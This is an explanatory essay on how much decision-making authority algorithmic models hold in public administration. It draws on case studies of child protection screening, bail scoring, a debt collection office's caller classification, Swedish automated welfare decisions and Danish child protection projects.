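# How much authority algorithmic models should have over decisions in public administration

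## What it means for a model to have authority over a public decision

Public authorities decide who receives a benefit, who gets home care, whether a foreign worker may enter the country and whether a child is safe at home. Caseworkers are the officials who prepare or make these decisions in individual cases. Many now use an algorithmic model, a computer procedure that turns case data into a score, class, ranking, text or decision. The dispute over how much authority these models should have is mainly about high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can seriously affect someone's income, care, family, liberty or legal status.

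The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence; Kentucky has scored criminal defendants for its bail judges since 1976. The practice is also widespread. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole register and found that 86% of the systems serve internal purposes. A large share only retrieve, summarise or draft. It is hard to say in the abstract whether such a tool has any authority over a decision, but easier after following a single case through an office.

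### One report, from the phone call to the appeal

Suppose a teacher in an American county calls the child protection hotline about a seven-year-old pupil, Daniel, who has come to school hungry for two weeks. The example follows a real procedure, though the details vary by state.

At intake, the first stage, a call screener (the caseworker on the hotline) takes down the teacher's account and works out who lives in the household. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners check the details against official records and then generate a risk score from 1 to 20, according to the county Department of Human Services' review of research on its own tool (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A risk score ranks a case by the predicted chance of a stated event, here that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. A model could be used even earlier. Some of the Canadian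 systems turn audio into transcripts and summaries, and if a summary of the teacher's call left out the two weeks, anyone who read only the summary would miss them.

The screener then "screens in" the report for investigation or "screens out" and closes it. American agencies received 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Agencies also sort screened-in reports by urgency. In Wisconsin, they respond within 24 hours or within five business days, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Wisconsin's Child Welfare Process Explained*. A model can supply the screening decision, the urgency rating, or both.

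If the county screens the report in, another caseworker assesses the family. In the usual process described in the Kansas Child Advocate's *How the Child Welfare System Works*, the caseworker may talk to Daniel, his parents, his doctor and his teachers, and then typically finds the allegation substantiated or unsubstantiated. The agency can then close the case, offer services at home or ask the juvenile court to step in. Its choice depends partly on the perceived risk of further maltreatment, which a model could also estimate.

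The agency then has to give reasons. The New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules' *Notice of Determination of a Finding of Child Abuse or Neglect* requires a written notice that states the reasons for the finding and any right to challenge it. A language model could draft that notice. Lastly, people can appeal. Federal law obliges every state to hear people who disagree with an official finding of abuse or neglect, and the Administration for Children and Families reads it as also requiring timely notice of that right. Under New Hampshire's rules, a parent who does not request a hearing within 30 days loses the administrative appeal. A model might rank the incoming appeals or summarise the file for the person who hears them.

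The protections come at the end of this chain, but models tend to be used near the beginning. If a low score leads the screener to close the teacher's report, no investigator visits and nobody makes a finding that could be appealed on Daniel's behalf.

### Why caseworkers have discretion

At several of these points the law gives the caseworker discretion to choose between outcomes or to weigh the facts of a case. But certain calls to the Allegheny hotline, including those about bodily injury and sexual abuse, must be investigated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) excluded 19% of referrals for this reason before studying what screeners did with the rest. Daniel's case would most likely be one that the county may investigate or dismiss as it sees fit.

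Legislatures leave officials this discretion because they cannot describe every case in advance. Two weeks of hunger may result from neglect, a missing benefit payment or a mother's stay in hospital, and each calls for a different response. The screener must also consider facts that no prediction about the family covers, such as how many investigators are free and whether someone looked into the same household last month. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that frontline officials make the actual social policy, since their attention, leniency and judgement determine what welfare becomes for a particular person. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, writes that an official can soften a rule for one family, whereas a coded rule stays the same until someone redesigns the system, which is why some scholars hold that discretion has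 moved to the system's designers.

The main argument for using models is that people with discretion decide similar cases differently. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool in 2016, by the county's account, child welfare screeners sent investigators to nearly half of the lowest-risk families and closed a quarter of the highest-risk reports. These risk ratings presumably come from the model itself, so the figures are stronger evidence that screeners disagreed with the model than that they were wrong. Still, two children in the same situation should not be treated differently because different screeners took the calls.

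### Three kinds of model

Some models are sets of rules that people wrote by hand. From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky used a table for bail that gave a defendant seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A total of 14 or more counted as "high risk".

A predictive model's weights come from past cases. To build the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, developers began with nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and about 800 pieces of administrative data, and looked for the combinations that best predicted what later happened to the children.

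Language models produce text, such as a summary of a call, an answer to a question about a file, or a draft letter. Even if they never output a number, they affect what a caseworker reads and therefore what information the caseworker can weigh.

A model's sophistication does not determine how much authority it has over a decision. An agency can make a crude points table binding and leave a sophisticated predictor unused.

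### Six roles a model can have

A model's authority depends on the role an agency gives it in the decision procedure. In the table, the report about Daniel and its assumed score of 19 out of 20 stay the same, and only the model's role changes.

| Role of the model | What happens to the report about Daniel | Who can still choose another outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running in shadow mode | The computer stores the 19, and nobody working on the case sees it | The screener, exactly as before |
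| Sorting the queue | The report moves ahead of forty others | The screener, who reaches it sooner |
| Advising | The screener sees the 19 next to the teacher's account | The screener |
| Setting a default | The form opens with "investigate" already selected | A screener or supervisor who overrides it |
| Binding the official | The screener has to open an investigation and sign for it | Nobody who handles the case |
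| Issuing the decision | The system opens the investigation and sends out the notice | Nobody, until someone complains or appeals |

Shadow mode means running a model on live cases without letting it affect decisions, so that an agency can compare its output with what staff decide. Researchers in Allegheny County made a similar comparison after the fact. They calculated the scores that referrals from before the launch would have received and compared them with the decisions screeners had made without the model.

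A model that only sorts cases sometimes has little authority. One Canadian model, for example, picks out employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. But on a child protection hotline, putting a report at the back of the queue can leave a child in danger waiting for days, even though an official makes every decision.

An override is a person's decision to depart from the model's output. The official handling a case can override a default but has no power to change a binding output. The economist Alex Albright uses a coarser scale, reproduced in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), with four levels: no algorithm, predictions, predictions with recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. The last level covers both systems in which an official must sign and systems that need no official. The two are worth distinguishing, partly because legal definitions of an automated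 decision can depend on whether a person took part, and partly because a parent who phones the office in the first case reaches someone who knows the file. Michigan's unemployment insurance system was of the second kind. By Dedyaev's account, from 2013 it automatically attributed fraud to roughly 40,000 people.

One system can have several roles at once. In Allegheny County, if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the default is to screen in. If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are seven or older, the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override both defaults. In all other cases the score is advisory. Investigators never see the score, so the model has no role once the county has decided to investigate. Allegheny County DHS concludes that the score does not affect the decision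 to open a case or remove a child. That is right about the investigator's judgement of a given family, but the score helped select which families were investigated.

### Formal and effective authority

All six roles describe what policy provides for. Formal authority is the decision-making power that law or policy assigns to a person or system. A model's effective authority is how much the outcome changes when the model's output changes and the case stays the same. A model can have more or less effective authority than its formal authority suggests.

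The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a similar distinction for firms, between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. In its theory, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but will let it pass if she knows much less about the matter and their aims are not too far apart. If the superior informs herself properly with probability *E*, and the subordinate has an informed proposal with probability *e*, she accepts an informed proposal on trust with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. The same reasoning applies when a supervisor reviews a model's recommendations. If the supervisor has time to study one file in five and the model produces a recommendation for every file, the recommendation settles 80% of cases, although the supervisor retains every formal power. Overload and urgency lower *E*, and the Allegheny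 intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day.

The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike Aghion and Tirole's subordinates, has no career or interests. But its builders choose what it predicts, and that target can be closer to or further from what the agency cares about. The first Allegheny model also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

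*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, notes that whoever controls which evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without any say in its final approval. The summary of the teacher's call would influence the decision in this way.

Effective authority can be measured, at least in principle. Suppose screeners would investigate 40 of 100 otherwise identical reports like the one about Daniel if the screen showed a score of 8, and 55 if it showed 19. Raising the score then has an effect of 15 percentage points, whether the policy manual calls the score advice, support or a mandatory rule. A binding output could change the decision in all 100 cases, while a model in shadow mode would change none.

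*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this quantity as algorithmic sensitivity. *Y*(high) is the outcome of a case when the official sees the more favourable score, and *Y*(low) is the outcome when the official sees the less favourable one, with a favourable decision counted as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. The sensitivity is the average of *Y*(high) − *Y*(low) over all cases. Opposite effects cancel in this average, so 20 decisions in 100 that follow the score and 5 that react against it also give a sensitivity of 15 points.

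They then measured it in admissions at a selective American university. Two models of similar accuracy gave different scores to 73.2% of 19,545 applications, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores at random. Showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error leaves room for an effect of about one point, which would matter somewhat when only about 5% of applicants are admitted. Admission rates still rose steadily with the displayed score. Officers often valued the same strengths that raised the scores, so high agreement between an official and a model is poor evidence of the model's authority.

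In child protection, by contrast, a label overstated the model's authority. According to an earlier description in Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, allegations with the highest scores, those at the threshold for "mandatory screen in", "must be investigated". But supervisors could approve exceptions, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in only 66% of the referrals labeled mandatory. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) puts the share at 61% over a somewhat later period. Both percentages overstate the model's effect, because screeners would have investigated many of the same families anyway. Among referrals whose correctly calculated score reached the threshold, the screen-in rate rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% after it. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something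 other than the tool may have contributed to the 13-point rise.

Changing a model's role can change its effect even when the scores stay the same. Kentucky's judges already knew whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk when a new law in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for the low and moderate groups. Albright compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, at 13 and 14 points. Lenient decisions for those just below it rose by 50% according to McKay, or by 30–40% according to the abstract of Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, while decisions for those just above it did not change. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime or failed to appear in court.

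Many experiments measure a score's effect by showing it to officials in some cases and withholding it in others, and they treat each case as independent. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that this can mislead because people like to be consistent. A judge who sees scores for only a fraction of defendants may ignore the scores, or may learn their pattern and apply it to the other defendants. Either way, the comparison would understate the effect of providing a score in every case.

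### Why the question has two parts

How authority is divided between caseworkers and models is an empirical question, and the answer differs from office to office. That answer does not settle how authority should be divided, which is a moral, legal and practical question. If the 15 extra investigations reach 15 children in danger, the county has a reason to give the score more weight, but if they reach 15 families who had merely fallen behind on the rent, it has a reason to give the score less. The effect is 15 points in both cases, and the definition that Lee and colleagues use deliberately assumes nothing about which decision was correct. A result near zero is just as ambiguous, since experienced staff could already know what the score would show, or staff could be ignoring a useful warning.

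Full knowledge of the outcomes would not be enough either, because someone would still have to decide how many needless investigations one prevented injury justifies, and whether a family is owed a decision by a person who could have decided otherwise. What those judgements mean in practice depends on the facts. A county board that resolves that its model shall only advise has set the model's formal role, but the model's score could still change the outcome in two cases out of a hundred or in sixty.

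## How sociologists analyse agency between caseworkers and algorithms

Suppose again that screeners investigate 15 more reports in every hundred when the screen shows a score of 19 instead of 8. This difference measures the model's effect but doesn't explain it. Some screeners may trust the score, while others may fear blame if they ignore it. To find out, sociologists sit beside caseworkers, listen to their calls and watch how they use the score in reaching a decision. They are studying the distribution of agency, which is how people, models, rules and organisations share the capacity to shape an outcome.

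Much of this research draws on valuation studies, a field founded to examine how things come to have value. The field got its own journal in 2013.

### From value to agency

Valuation is the practical work by which people establish what something is good for and how much it is worth. The editorial *For What It's Worth* (Helgesson and Muniesa, 2013) treats value as the outcome of this work, not as a fixed property of the object. It compares value to a bridge, which is a social construction because it takes organised work to build, but which does not need people's belief to stay up. In the same way, value can be objective if people do the demanding work of making it so. It still depends on the situation, the purpose and the means of valuing, so two accountants can value the same financial asset differently.

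A risk score that is good for deciding which report to read first may be bad for deciding whether to take a child from home. Even the model's measured accuracy depends on which outcome people chose to predict and which cases they chose to include. But once those choices are made, a model that ranks families no better than chance is useless for ranking them, whatever the office's staff think of it.

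Helgesson and Muniesa use the film *Moneyball* to show how value leads to agency. In the film, the manager of a baseball team with little money and a young economics graduate pick players by statistics. The new way of valuing players also changed how the team scouted and who did the scouting. An office that introduces a model faces something similar, because deciding what the model is good for also means deciding what it should do and what to leave to the caseworkers. Ratner and Schrøder make this explicit in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, where they report that the developers they studied could not value a model without settling how much power to give it.

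Sociologists can analyse agency by following a decision from beginning to end. At each point, they note who or what handled the case and compare what arrived with what left. Anything that changed the case had a part in the outcome, whether it was a supervisor, a form or a coloured box on a screen. They do not assume beforehand which of these mattered most, a rule known as symmetry. The sociologist David Bloor proposed symmetry in 1976 for the study of scientific beliefs, asking that true and false beliefs get the same kind of explanation. Michel Callon extended it in 1986 to people and things.

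Callon, Bruno Latour and others built actor-network theory on the extended rule. In Latour's vocabulary, a mediator is a person or thing that changes what it passes on. The Allegheny screen that replaces the number 19 with the words "high-risk protocol" is a mediator, while a cable that delivers the 19 intact hardly counts as one. In a dialogue in Latour (2005), *Reassembling the social*, a professor tells a student that tools "always modify the goals you had in mind", and that this is what the word "actor" means. Many readers take this odd use of the word as a claim that machines have intentions, but the editors who introduce one of Latour's essays deny this. Their example is a car engine, which will not do 100 miles per gallon just because the driver wants it to. The engine's "agency" need only mean that its construction limits what people can do with it.

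A choice can also take effect far from where someone made it. In *Reassembling Agency* (2025), Francis Lee points out that a laboratory that imports an algorithm, a dataset or a pretrained model also imports the choices of the people who made it. A welfare office may get these from a vendor or another department's IT unit, and its caseworkers may never meet the people who made them.

### Disputes inside the laboratory

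Lee and Helgesson (2020), in *Styles of Valuation*, developed the approach in a bioscience laboratory that processed large numbers of samples. They objected to research that treats technology as having one predetermined effect and portrays the people in such places as "cultural dopes", the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's term for imaginary people who merely act out what their culture prescribes. The laboratory's staff held conflicting views about how best to divide work between algorithms, robots and people. Staff praised the algorithms that generated instructions for the sample-handling robots for keeping human subjectivity out of the selection of samples, but also complained that the algorithms destroyed the "raw data".

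Lee has since named the two styles behind this disagreement. In the "concentrated" style, researchers want to know each specimen closely, distrust data that strangers collected, and worry that software will remove something real. In the "panoramic" style, researchers have too many samples to know each one, worry about noise from the measuring machines, and rely on automatic cleaning to remove it. Lee adds an "emergent" style from machine learning, in which researchers focus on preparing data and judge the result by how well it predicts cases held back for testing. A computer scientist told him that about 85% of machine learning work is data work, and admitted to exaggerating a little. So even the style that leaves the most to the machine depends on people to decide what good data are and what counts as success.

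The disagreement among biologists applies fairly well to caseworkers. An investigator who has stood in Daniel's kitchen has a "concentrated" reason to trust what she saw there, while a manager who has to treat thousands of reports alike has a "panoramic" reason to prefer the score. When the investigator ignores the score, the manager may call it resistance to technology, but their disagreement is about what good casework is.

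In a 2017 article, the anthropologist Nick Seaver argued that an algorithm is unstable and is made what it is by the practices of the people who engage with it, rather than being one technical object that then enters various cultures. *Angry Citizens and Black Belt Employees* (Justesen and Plesner, 2024) builds on this idea in a study of a debt collection office. Taken literally, Seaver's argument makes it hard to say that two offices use the same model, and a county that wants to learn from its neighbour needs to be able to say that. It is more useful to read the argument as a weaker claim that the same code can have different effects in two offices because they display the output differently, show it to different people, or treat staff who ignore it differently.

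### The rival account

Plenty of research is gloomier. In a 2020 review of algorithms at work, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin argued that employees face pressure to follow recommendations even where they may in principle decide otherwise. Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy described credit scoring in 2013 as an independent force that structures people's life chances. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) wrote that the people who used to do a bureaucracy's classifying now disappear behind an "algorithmic curtain".

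In contrast, Justesen and Plesner collect studies in which employees keep a good deal of control. Police officers in Sarah Brayne's research sometimes disregarded predictions because they knew the neighbourhood. Farzana Dudhwala and Lotta Björklund Larsen found that staff "recalibrated" results that clashed with their own knowledge, which often meant doing something else.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the situations differ. A credit score can settle a loan application without involving anyone who knows the applicant, whereas a police officer can decide how to act on a prediction. Employees who override a model in one case may also still feel pressure to follow it in others. Screeners in Allegheny County departed from about a third of the recommendations labelled mandatory, yet the tool may still have raised the number of investigations. Whether a model takes agency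 away from employees therefore depends a great deal on the office, so close studies of single offices are useful.

### From a payment record to a frowning face

Justesen and Plesner spent 12 months in 2018 and 2019 at a Scandinavian public office they call "the Center", which collects unpaid parking fines, day-care bills and similar debts. About 30 caseworkers take calls from people who owe money, explain the bills and arrange monthly instalments. The researchers sat next to the caseworkers, within view of their screens, and listened to 278 calls on headsets. They also conducted 22 interviews, mostly with caseworkers, whom they questioned both before and after the office introduced a predictive model.

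The idea for the model came from a manager who had worked with credit scoring in the financial sector. The model would classify each caller and send the call to the caseworker best suited to that type of person. The project team first had to decide what to predict, and chose the likelihood that a call would end in a payment agreement. They considered age, gender, number of children, marital status and district as predictors, but the law ruled out some of these and there was no data for others. One predictor they kept was the person's debt and payment history over the past two years. The team considered calling the result "willingness to pay" but chose "readiness to pay". The classes were high, medium and low, plus "unknown" for people the system could not identify.

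The design of the classes assumed that callers could afford to pay, so only their motivation was in question, and that they were calling about payment. The word "readiness" obscured both assumptions. Many of the calls the researchers heard were in fact about mistakes the authorities had made. A woman who had refused for a year to pay an incorrect bill would presumably look much like someone who did not care.

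The managers at the Center insisted that the readiness classes did not rank anybody. Fourcade distinguishes nominal classification, which sorts things by kind without ranking them, from ordinal classification, which ranks them regardless of the distance between them. A third type, cardinal classification, measures magnitude. The managers meant readiness to be nominal, with each caller getting the kind of conversation that suited them. The office's legal department relied on this reading when it found the project lawful, since unequal service would have been illegal.

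The ranking began almost at once, because "high", "medium" and "low" are already an order. During the design work, people began to call the high group "easy", the low group "difficult" and the medium group worth extra time. Caseworkers were to spend less time on the low group and pass them on to another authority. A project manager said there was zero chance that these people would ever agree to instalments. He knew that the model produced uncertain probabilities, but he described people with a poor payment record as people who will "never pay". He also said that with this group "we don't want to listen to all that whining".

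The caseworkers would have only a few seconds to take in the caller's class before they picked up the phone, so the team wanted a symbol. The team rejected traffic lights and animals and held a staff competition. The winning icons were a happy yellow face with a thumb up, a half-happy face, and a frowning face with its thumb down. A ghost stood for unknown callers and a monkey for a system error.

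Once the faces appeared on their screens, caseworkers read them as signs of citizens' moods and seldom talked about readiness to pay. They called the frowning icon "the angry one" or, although it was yellow, the "red smiley". One caseworker said that the icon made him think of a difficult citizen and take a sip of water before answering. Another said that on seeing it she put up her defences, stopped answering emails and gave the call her full attention. The managers had wanted shorter, more perfunctory calls for the low class, which is close to the opposite. The icon is a clear example of a mediator here because it turned a statistical estimate about instalments into a warning about somebody's temper.

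### What the caseworkers did on the phone

The researchers saw no connection between the warning icon and the caller's mood. Callers were very rarely angry. Most were calm and polite, and many ended the call by thanking the caseworker. When asked between calls, the caseworkers agreed.

They also paid the icons little attention once a conversation had begun. They listened, asked questions and searched the case documents and payment rules on their two screens. The office had provided script cards with standard phrases for each class of caller, but Justesen and Plesner never saw anyone use them.

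The interviews and the observations gave different results. Caseworkers handled the calls much as they had before, but a survey of staff would probably have suggested that the model shaped how they treated people, and a reader of the project plan would have expected it to decide how much time each caller got. This is the best argument for the ethnographic method, and a reason to doubt any study of a model's influence that relies on what employees say about it.

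Justesen and Plesner's observations of the calls are limited evidence that the model had no effect. The rollout was incomplete, and many calls had no icon. They did not compare the length of calls or the number of payment agreements across the classes, so they could have missed a modest difference. A caseworker may also be slower to cut a caller short when a researcher is listening. And if the system had sent a caller to a different caseworker, the result could have been different without either of them noticing. The model's effective authority over the calls looks small, but nobody has measured it.

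The caseworkers also had unusually good conditions. They were skilled clerks with broad knowledge of the rules, the person concerned was on the line and could explain, and nobody seems to have enforced the scripts. On a child protection hotline, the default leaves caseworkers less room for judgement, and they cannot ask the parents, who are not on the call.

The model also had an unintended effect, because matching callers with caseworkers meant that managers had to sort the caseworkers too. The managers disagreed about whether the groups were a ranking. One spoke of a "lowest level" from which new employees would work their way up, while another kept telling the staff that the groups were "not good-better-best". The staff mostly understood them as a ranking, and talked about "supermen" and about having "the black belt". One employee, who had not yet reached that level, assumed that the difficult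 callers would go to the office's star performer, but management wanted people with his skills to work on the medium group, where persuasion might work. The office had ranked caseworkers informally before, but using the model gave managers a reason to write a ranking down.

Justesen and Plesner call this multiplication of categories "cascading classifications". The phrase is apt, though no step had to lead to the next. With three plain letters instead of three faces, there might have been no "angry" citizens.

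### Who does what in a Swedish benefit decision

The caseworkers in the debt office could work around the model because they still handled every call. Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the country's first municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the short-term support for people whose other income does not cover their needs. In *Digital Discretion*, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022) applied the rule of symmetry literally, recording step by step what people did and what software did. To do this, they went through the application procedure themselves, read municipal reports and conducted 11 interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers.

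The software is robotic process automation, which logs in to existing programs and does the copying and checking that an employee would otherwise do. It follows rules that people wrote and does not learn from past cases. The table summarises Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen's account.

| Step | What people do | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The applicant enters income, expenses and household members, with help from a civil servant if needed | Displays the questions and the legal conditions, and generates appointment times for the next day |
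| Meeting | A caseworker for labour market issues checks the applicant's search for work and draws up an activity plan | Keeps the plan on file |
| Checking | Staff ask roughly every tenth applicant for documents | Copies the application into the case system, fetches data on other benefits and checks for a working activity plan |
| Decision | Caseworkers deal with complicated refusals | Generates a full approval, a partial approval or a refusal, and sends notice of it |
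| Appeal | A civil servant explains how to appeal, and caseworkers review the appeal | Receives appeals online since July 2019 |

According to Trelleborg municipality, the software handles 85% of digital applications at least in part and 30% from start to finish. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen conclude that caseworkers' role as decision makers has clearly diminished. Staff at the debt office could ignore a machine-learning model, while in Trelleborg simple rules produced decisions.

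The step-by-step account also qualifies the figure of 30%. A manager explained that the municipality had filmed a caseworker at work and turned the film into the robot's program, so one person's way of handling a file became the pattern for all the automatic decisions. The software also checks whether the applicant has an activity plan, which a caseworker draws up after a conversation. The same manager regarded that conversation as part of the decision. If the caseworker judges that a man with a bad back can look for work, her judgement affects the decision through the plan, even if no person handles the application afterwards and, on paper, the software alone decided.

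Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen give a favourable account of what this did for fairness, efficiency and the quality of the work, but they note that this is the municipality's perspective. They interviewed no applicants and did not examine whether the decisions were fair and uniform. Some of the praise in their interviews is hard to take at face value. A municipal report calls the software an objective decision-maker whose decisions are correct because they follow the rules, but rules can be bad, and a program can apply a good rule to the wrong facts.

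### Whether symmetry blurs responsibility

Actor-network theory describes people and machines in the same terms, which may obscure the fact that only people are responsible. The information systems scholar Geoff Walsham raised this objection in 1997, as did the anthropologist Lucy Suchman in 2003. Suppose Trelleborg wrongly refuses somebody rent money. An actor-network account would list the applicant, a platform, a film, a caseworker, a national database and a robot as contributors, but the applicant wants to know who will correct the mistake. A robot cannot apologise, explain itself to a court or lose its job, and with so many contributors, each person on the list can blame another.

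The interviews in Trelleborg suggest that this philosophical worry also arises in practice. The caseworkers there understood that automation had relieved them of some responsibility for decisions. One welcomed being able to concentrate on the law instead of on applicants who might be disappointed or threatening. A civil servant at the help desk said that staff explain how to appeal but do not write the appeal, because they cannot be held responsible if it fails. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen nevertheless write that caseworkers have final responsibility for decisions, but it is not obvious what that means for the 30% of applications that no caseworker handles.

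Lee answers that symmetry only forbids the researcher to decide in advance which actors shaped the result, and was never a claim that all actors are the same. Doganova, Giraudeau and colleagues (2014), in *Valuation Studies and the Critique of Valuation*, likewise deny that symmetry must lead to relativism about consequences. In their view, showing what went into a valuation opens it to discussion and may make somebody accountable for it.

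The debt office case supports them to some extent. An ordinary inquiry into a rude phone call would have stopped at the caseworker. Sociologists who treat the frowning face as a mediator also ask who put it on the screen, which leads them to a management team, a staff competition and a project manager who talked about whining. This identifies more people who may have something to answer for, but it shows only that they helped cause the outcome, which does not by itself make them answerable for it. If an agency published only a symmetrical description of its procedure, a refused applicant would learn in detail how the decision was made but not whom to hold to account. Someone has to add a rule about who is answerable, and the grounds for that rule are moral and legal.

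In practice, researchers cannot interview software, so much of what both studies report about it comes from people who commissioned it, built it or worked with it. A study that aims to treat people and software symmetrically can easily end up giving the managers' view of the software. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen acknowledge that they relied on a few people's descriptions. Their walk-through of the application helped, but it could not show how the decision routine treated a large number of different cases. To find that out, a researcher would need the program's logs or would have to test it on invented cases, varying one fact at a time.

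### Description without a limit

Even a perfect description would not establish how much a model should decide. If the caseworkers at the Center had followed their scripts and hurried the low-readiness callers off the line, Justesen and Plesner could have traced that chain of mediators just as carefully. They would have needed a standard from outside the method to call it wrong.

The field has argued about this for years. Doganova and colleagues, then the ten editors of *Valuation Studies*, wrote their piece as a series of disagreements, and printed one sentence with its letters replaced by x's because they could not agree whether to include it. They accept that a scholar may say that a metric has problematic consequences, and suggest that she explain the position from which she says it. They also warn that taking sides too early makes it harder to understand how a valuation works. That seems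 reasonable advice about the order of work. Hardly anyone at the debt office was using the model, and a researcher who arrived sure that it oppressed people might not have noticed this.

Researchers can often judge a model by a standard the office has already set for itself. The Center's lawyers had approved the model on the ground that everyone would get equally good service, while the project manager planned to give some people less time. A researcher can show that these two things conflict without bringing in her own values, and an office that takes its promises seriously then has a reason to change its approach.

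Relying on criticism from people inside a system does not work where those people are content. Trelleborg's managers and politicians were proud of their system, and the caseworkers had mostly come to accept it. Its instructions came in Swedish, English and Arabic, but applicants had to fill in the form in Swedish. Some applicants disliked the compulsory activity plans but got them anyway. Whether the language requirement or the plans were unfair depends on what the municipality owes to people who need money for rent, and nobody asked those people. An editorial in *Valuation Studies* (2024) concedes that researchers know much less about the experience of being valued than about the practices and devices used to do it. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen end by asking how much decision-making authority technology should have without human involvement, and leave the answer to further research.

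## How four Danish child protection models were given less and less to decide

The debt office and the town of Trelleborg both used their software on real cases. In Danish child protection, three municipalities and a group of researchers each tried to build a model between 2017 and 2022, but none of the four came into full use, even though the United Nations ranked Denmark first in the world for digital government. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four attempts. They conducted 39 interviews with project leaders, data scientists, municipal directors and others, and collected 63 documents and 45 media articles. They asked each interviewee to draw a timeline and mark the turning points.

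Their main concept is the "ethical plateau", which they take from the anthropologist Michael Fischer. It is the range of uses that people regard as acceptable at a given time. The range shifts, and a public scandal can change it suddenly. Because the concept describes only what people accept, a use can be well inside the plateau and still be wrong.

All four projects began under the same pressure. Danish municipalities must assess the severity of every report about a child within 24 hours, and the number of reports rose from 97,288 in 2015 to 138,099 in 2021.

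### Gladsaxe: finding families before anyone reports them

In 2017, officials in Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, thought that reports reached them too late. The head of child protection gave the example of a long-term unemployed woman who becomes pregnant. The employment office hears of the pregnancy first but doesn't pass the information on. The planned model would merge data from several departments, including parents' unemployment, substance abuse and missed appointments with the dentist or health nurse, to pick out families at risk before a child showed any symptoms. A caseworker would then contact the family and offer voluntary help.

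This is an extreme form of sorting the queue, because the model would have determined who entered it. A family that got a call could decline the offer. But no employee would see the data on the families the model did not select, so nobody could correct an omission until an ordinary report came in.

Gladsaxe presented this concealment as a way to protect privacy. A slide from 2018 shows the model as a "statistical black hole" that takes in everyone's data and lets staff see only the few families it selects. The argument assumes that surveillance needs a human watcher. It has some merit, since an employee who reads about a neighbour's drinking can gossip about it and software that only computes a score does not. But a call from child protection affects a family however that family was selected, and caseworkers who cannot see how the model selected the family cannot explain the call or notice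 a mistake. Families who were never called would also have had their records merged without their consent.

The law required that consent, so Gladsaxe asked the Ministry of the Interior for an exemption. The ministry liked the idea but refused, because it preferred to change the law for every municipality. In March 2018 the government cited Gladsaxe's application in its plan to combat "ghettos", as a way to find minority children whose parents came from countries where violence against children is legal. Newspapers then wrote about the surveillance of families, and critics objected to the secrecy, the risk of bias and the possible misuse of data. Several parties withdrew their support for the government's profiling plan. Without an exemption or a new law, Gladsaxe shelved the model before finishing it.

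Some people wanted the model. *Three Roads to Rome?* (Jørgensen, Webb and colleagues, 2021) cites a former chair of the government's children's council who argued that authorities should use whatever means necessary to find children at risk. It also cites a 2018 survey by the IT company KMD, in which more than half of local governments thought predictive algorithms would probably be common in child protection within five years.

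### RISK: scoring the reports that arrive

The researchers behind RISK, from VIA University College and Aarhus University, also started in 2017, but they wanted a model that did less. It would score reports only after they arrived and use only data that caseworkers could already look up. Poul Schmith's *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol af Beslutningsstøtten* (2021), a legal review that the project commissioned, describes it as a linear model that does not keep learning once in use.

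The first pilot ran in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring from November 2018 to February 2019. Caseworkers assessed a report and gave it a risk score, then saw the model's score and scored the report again. This let the researchers see how much the model changed the caseworkers' scores. Many caseworkers could not use the model's score because it came without reasons, so they could not tell which facts it already included and which ones only they knew.

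The researchers therefore planned a second pilot in which caseworkers, while still assessing a report, would see the score, the data behind it and the kinds of information that had raised or lowered it. A randomised trial would follow. At first, then, the researchers planned to enlarge the role of RISK's model, from something close to shadow mode to giving advice.

An ethics report from October 2018 called it "ethically sound to test the tool in practice", on the grounds that these decisions were full of dilemmas with or without a statistical tool. That is a weak argument, because a tool with a systematic error can make a difficult decision worse. A student working with a magazine soon found such an error. The model treated neglect as more severe the older the child was. Ratner and Schrøder attribute this to the overrepresentation of schoolchildren in the data, since schools send more reports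 than day-care centres do.

Critics also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. One professor called the project "irresponsible". The researchers defended themselves in the press, stamped their old reports as expired and began to present the model mainly as something to study. One of them said that algorithms were too dangerous to release without research on their consequences.

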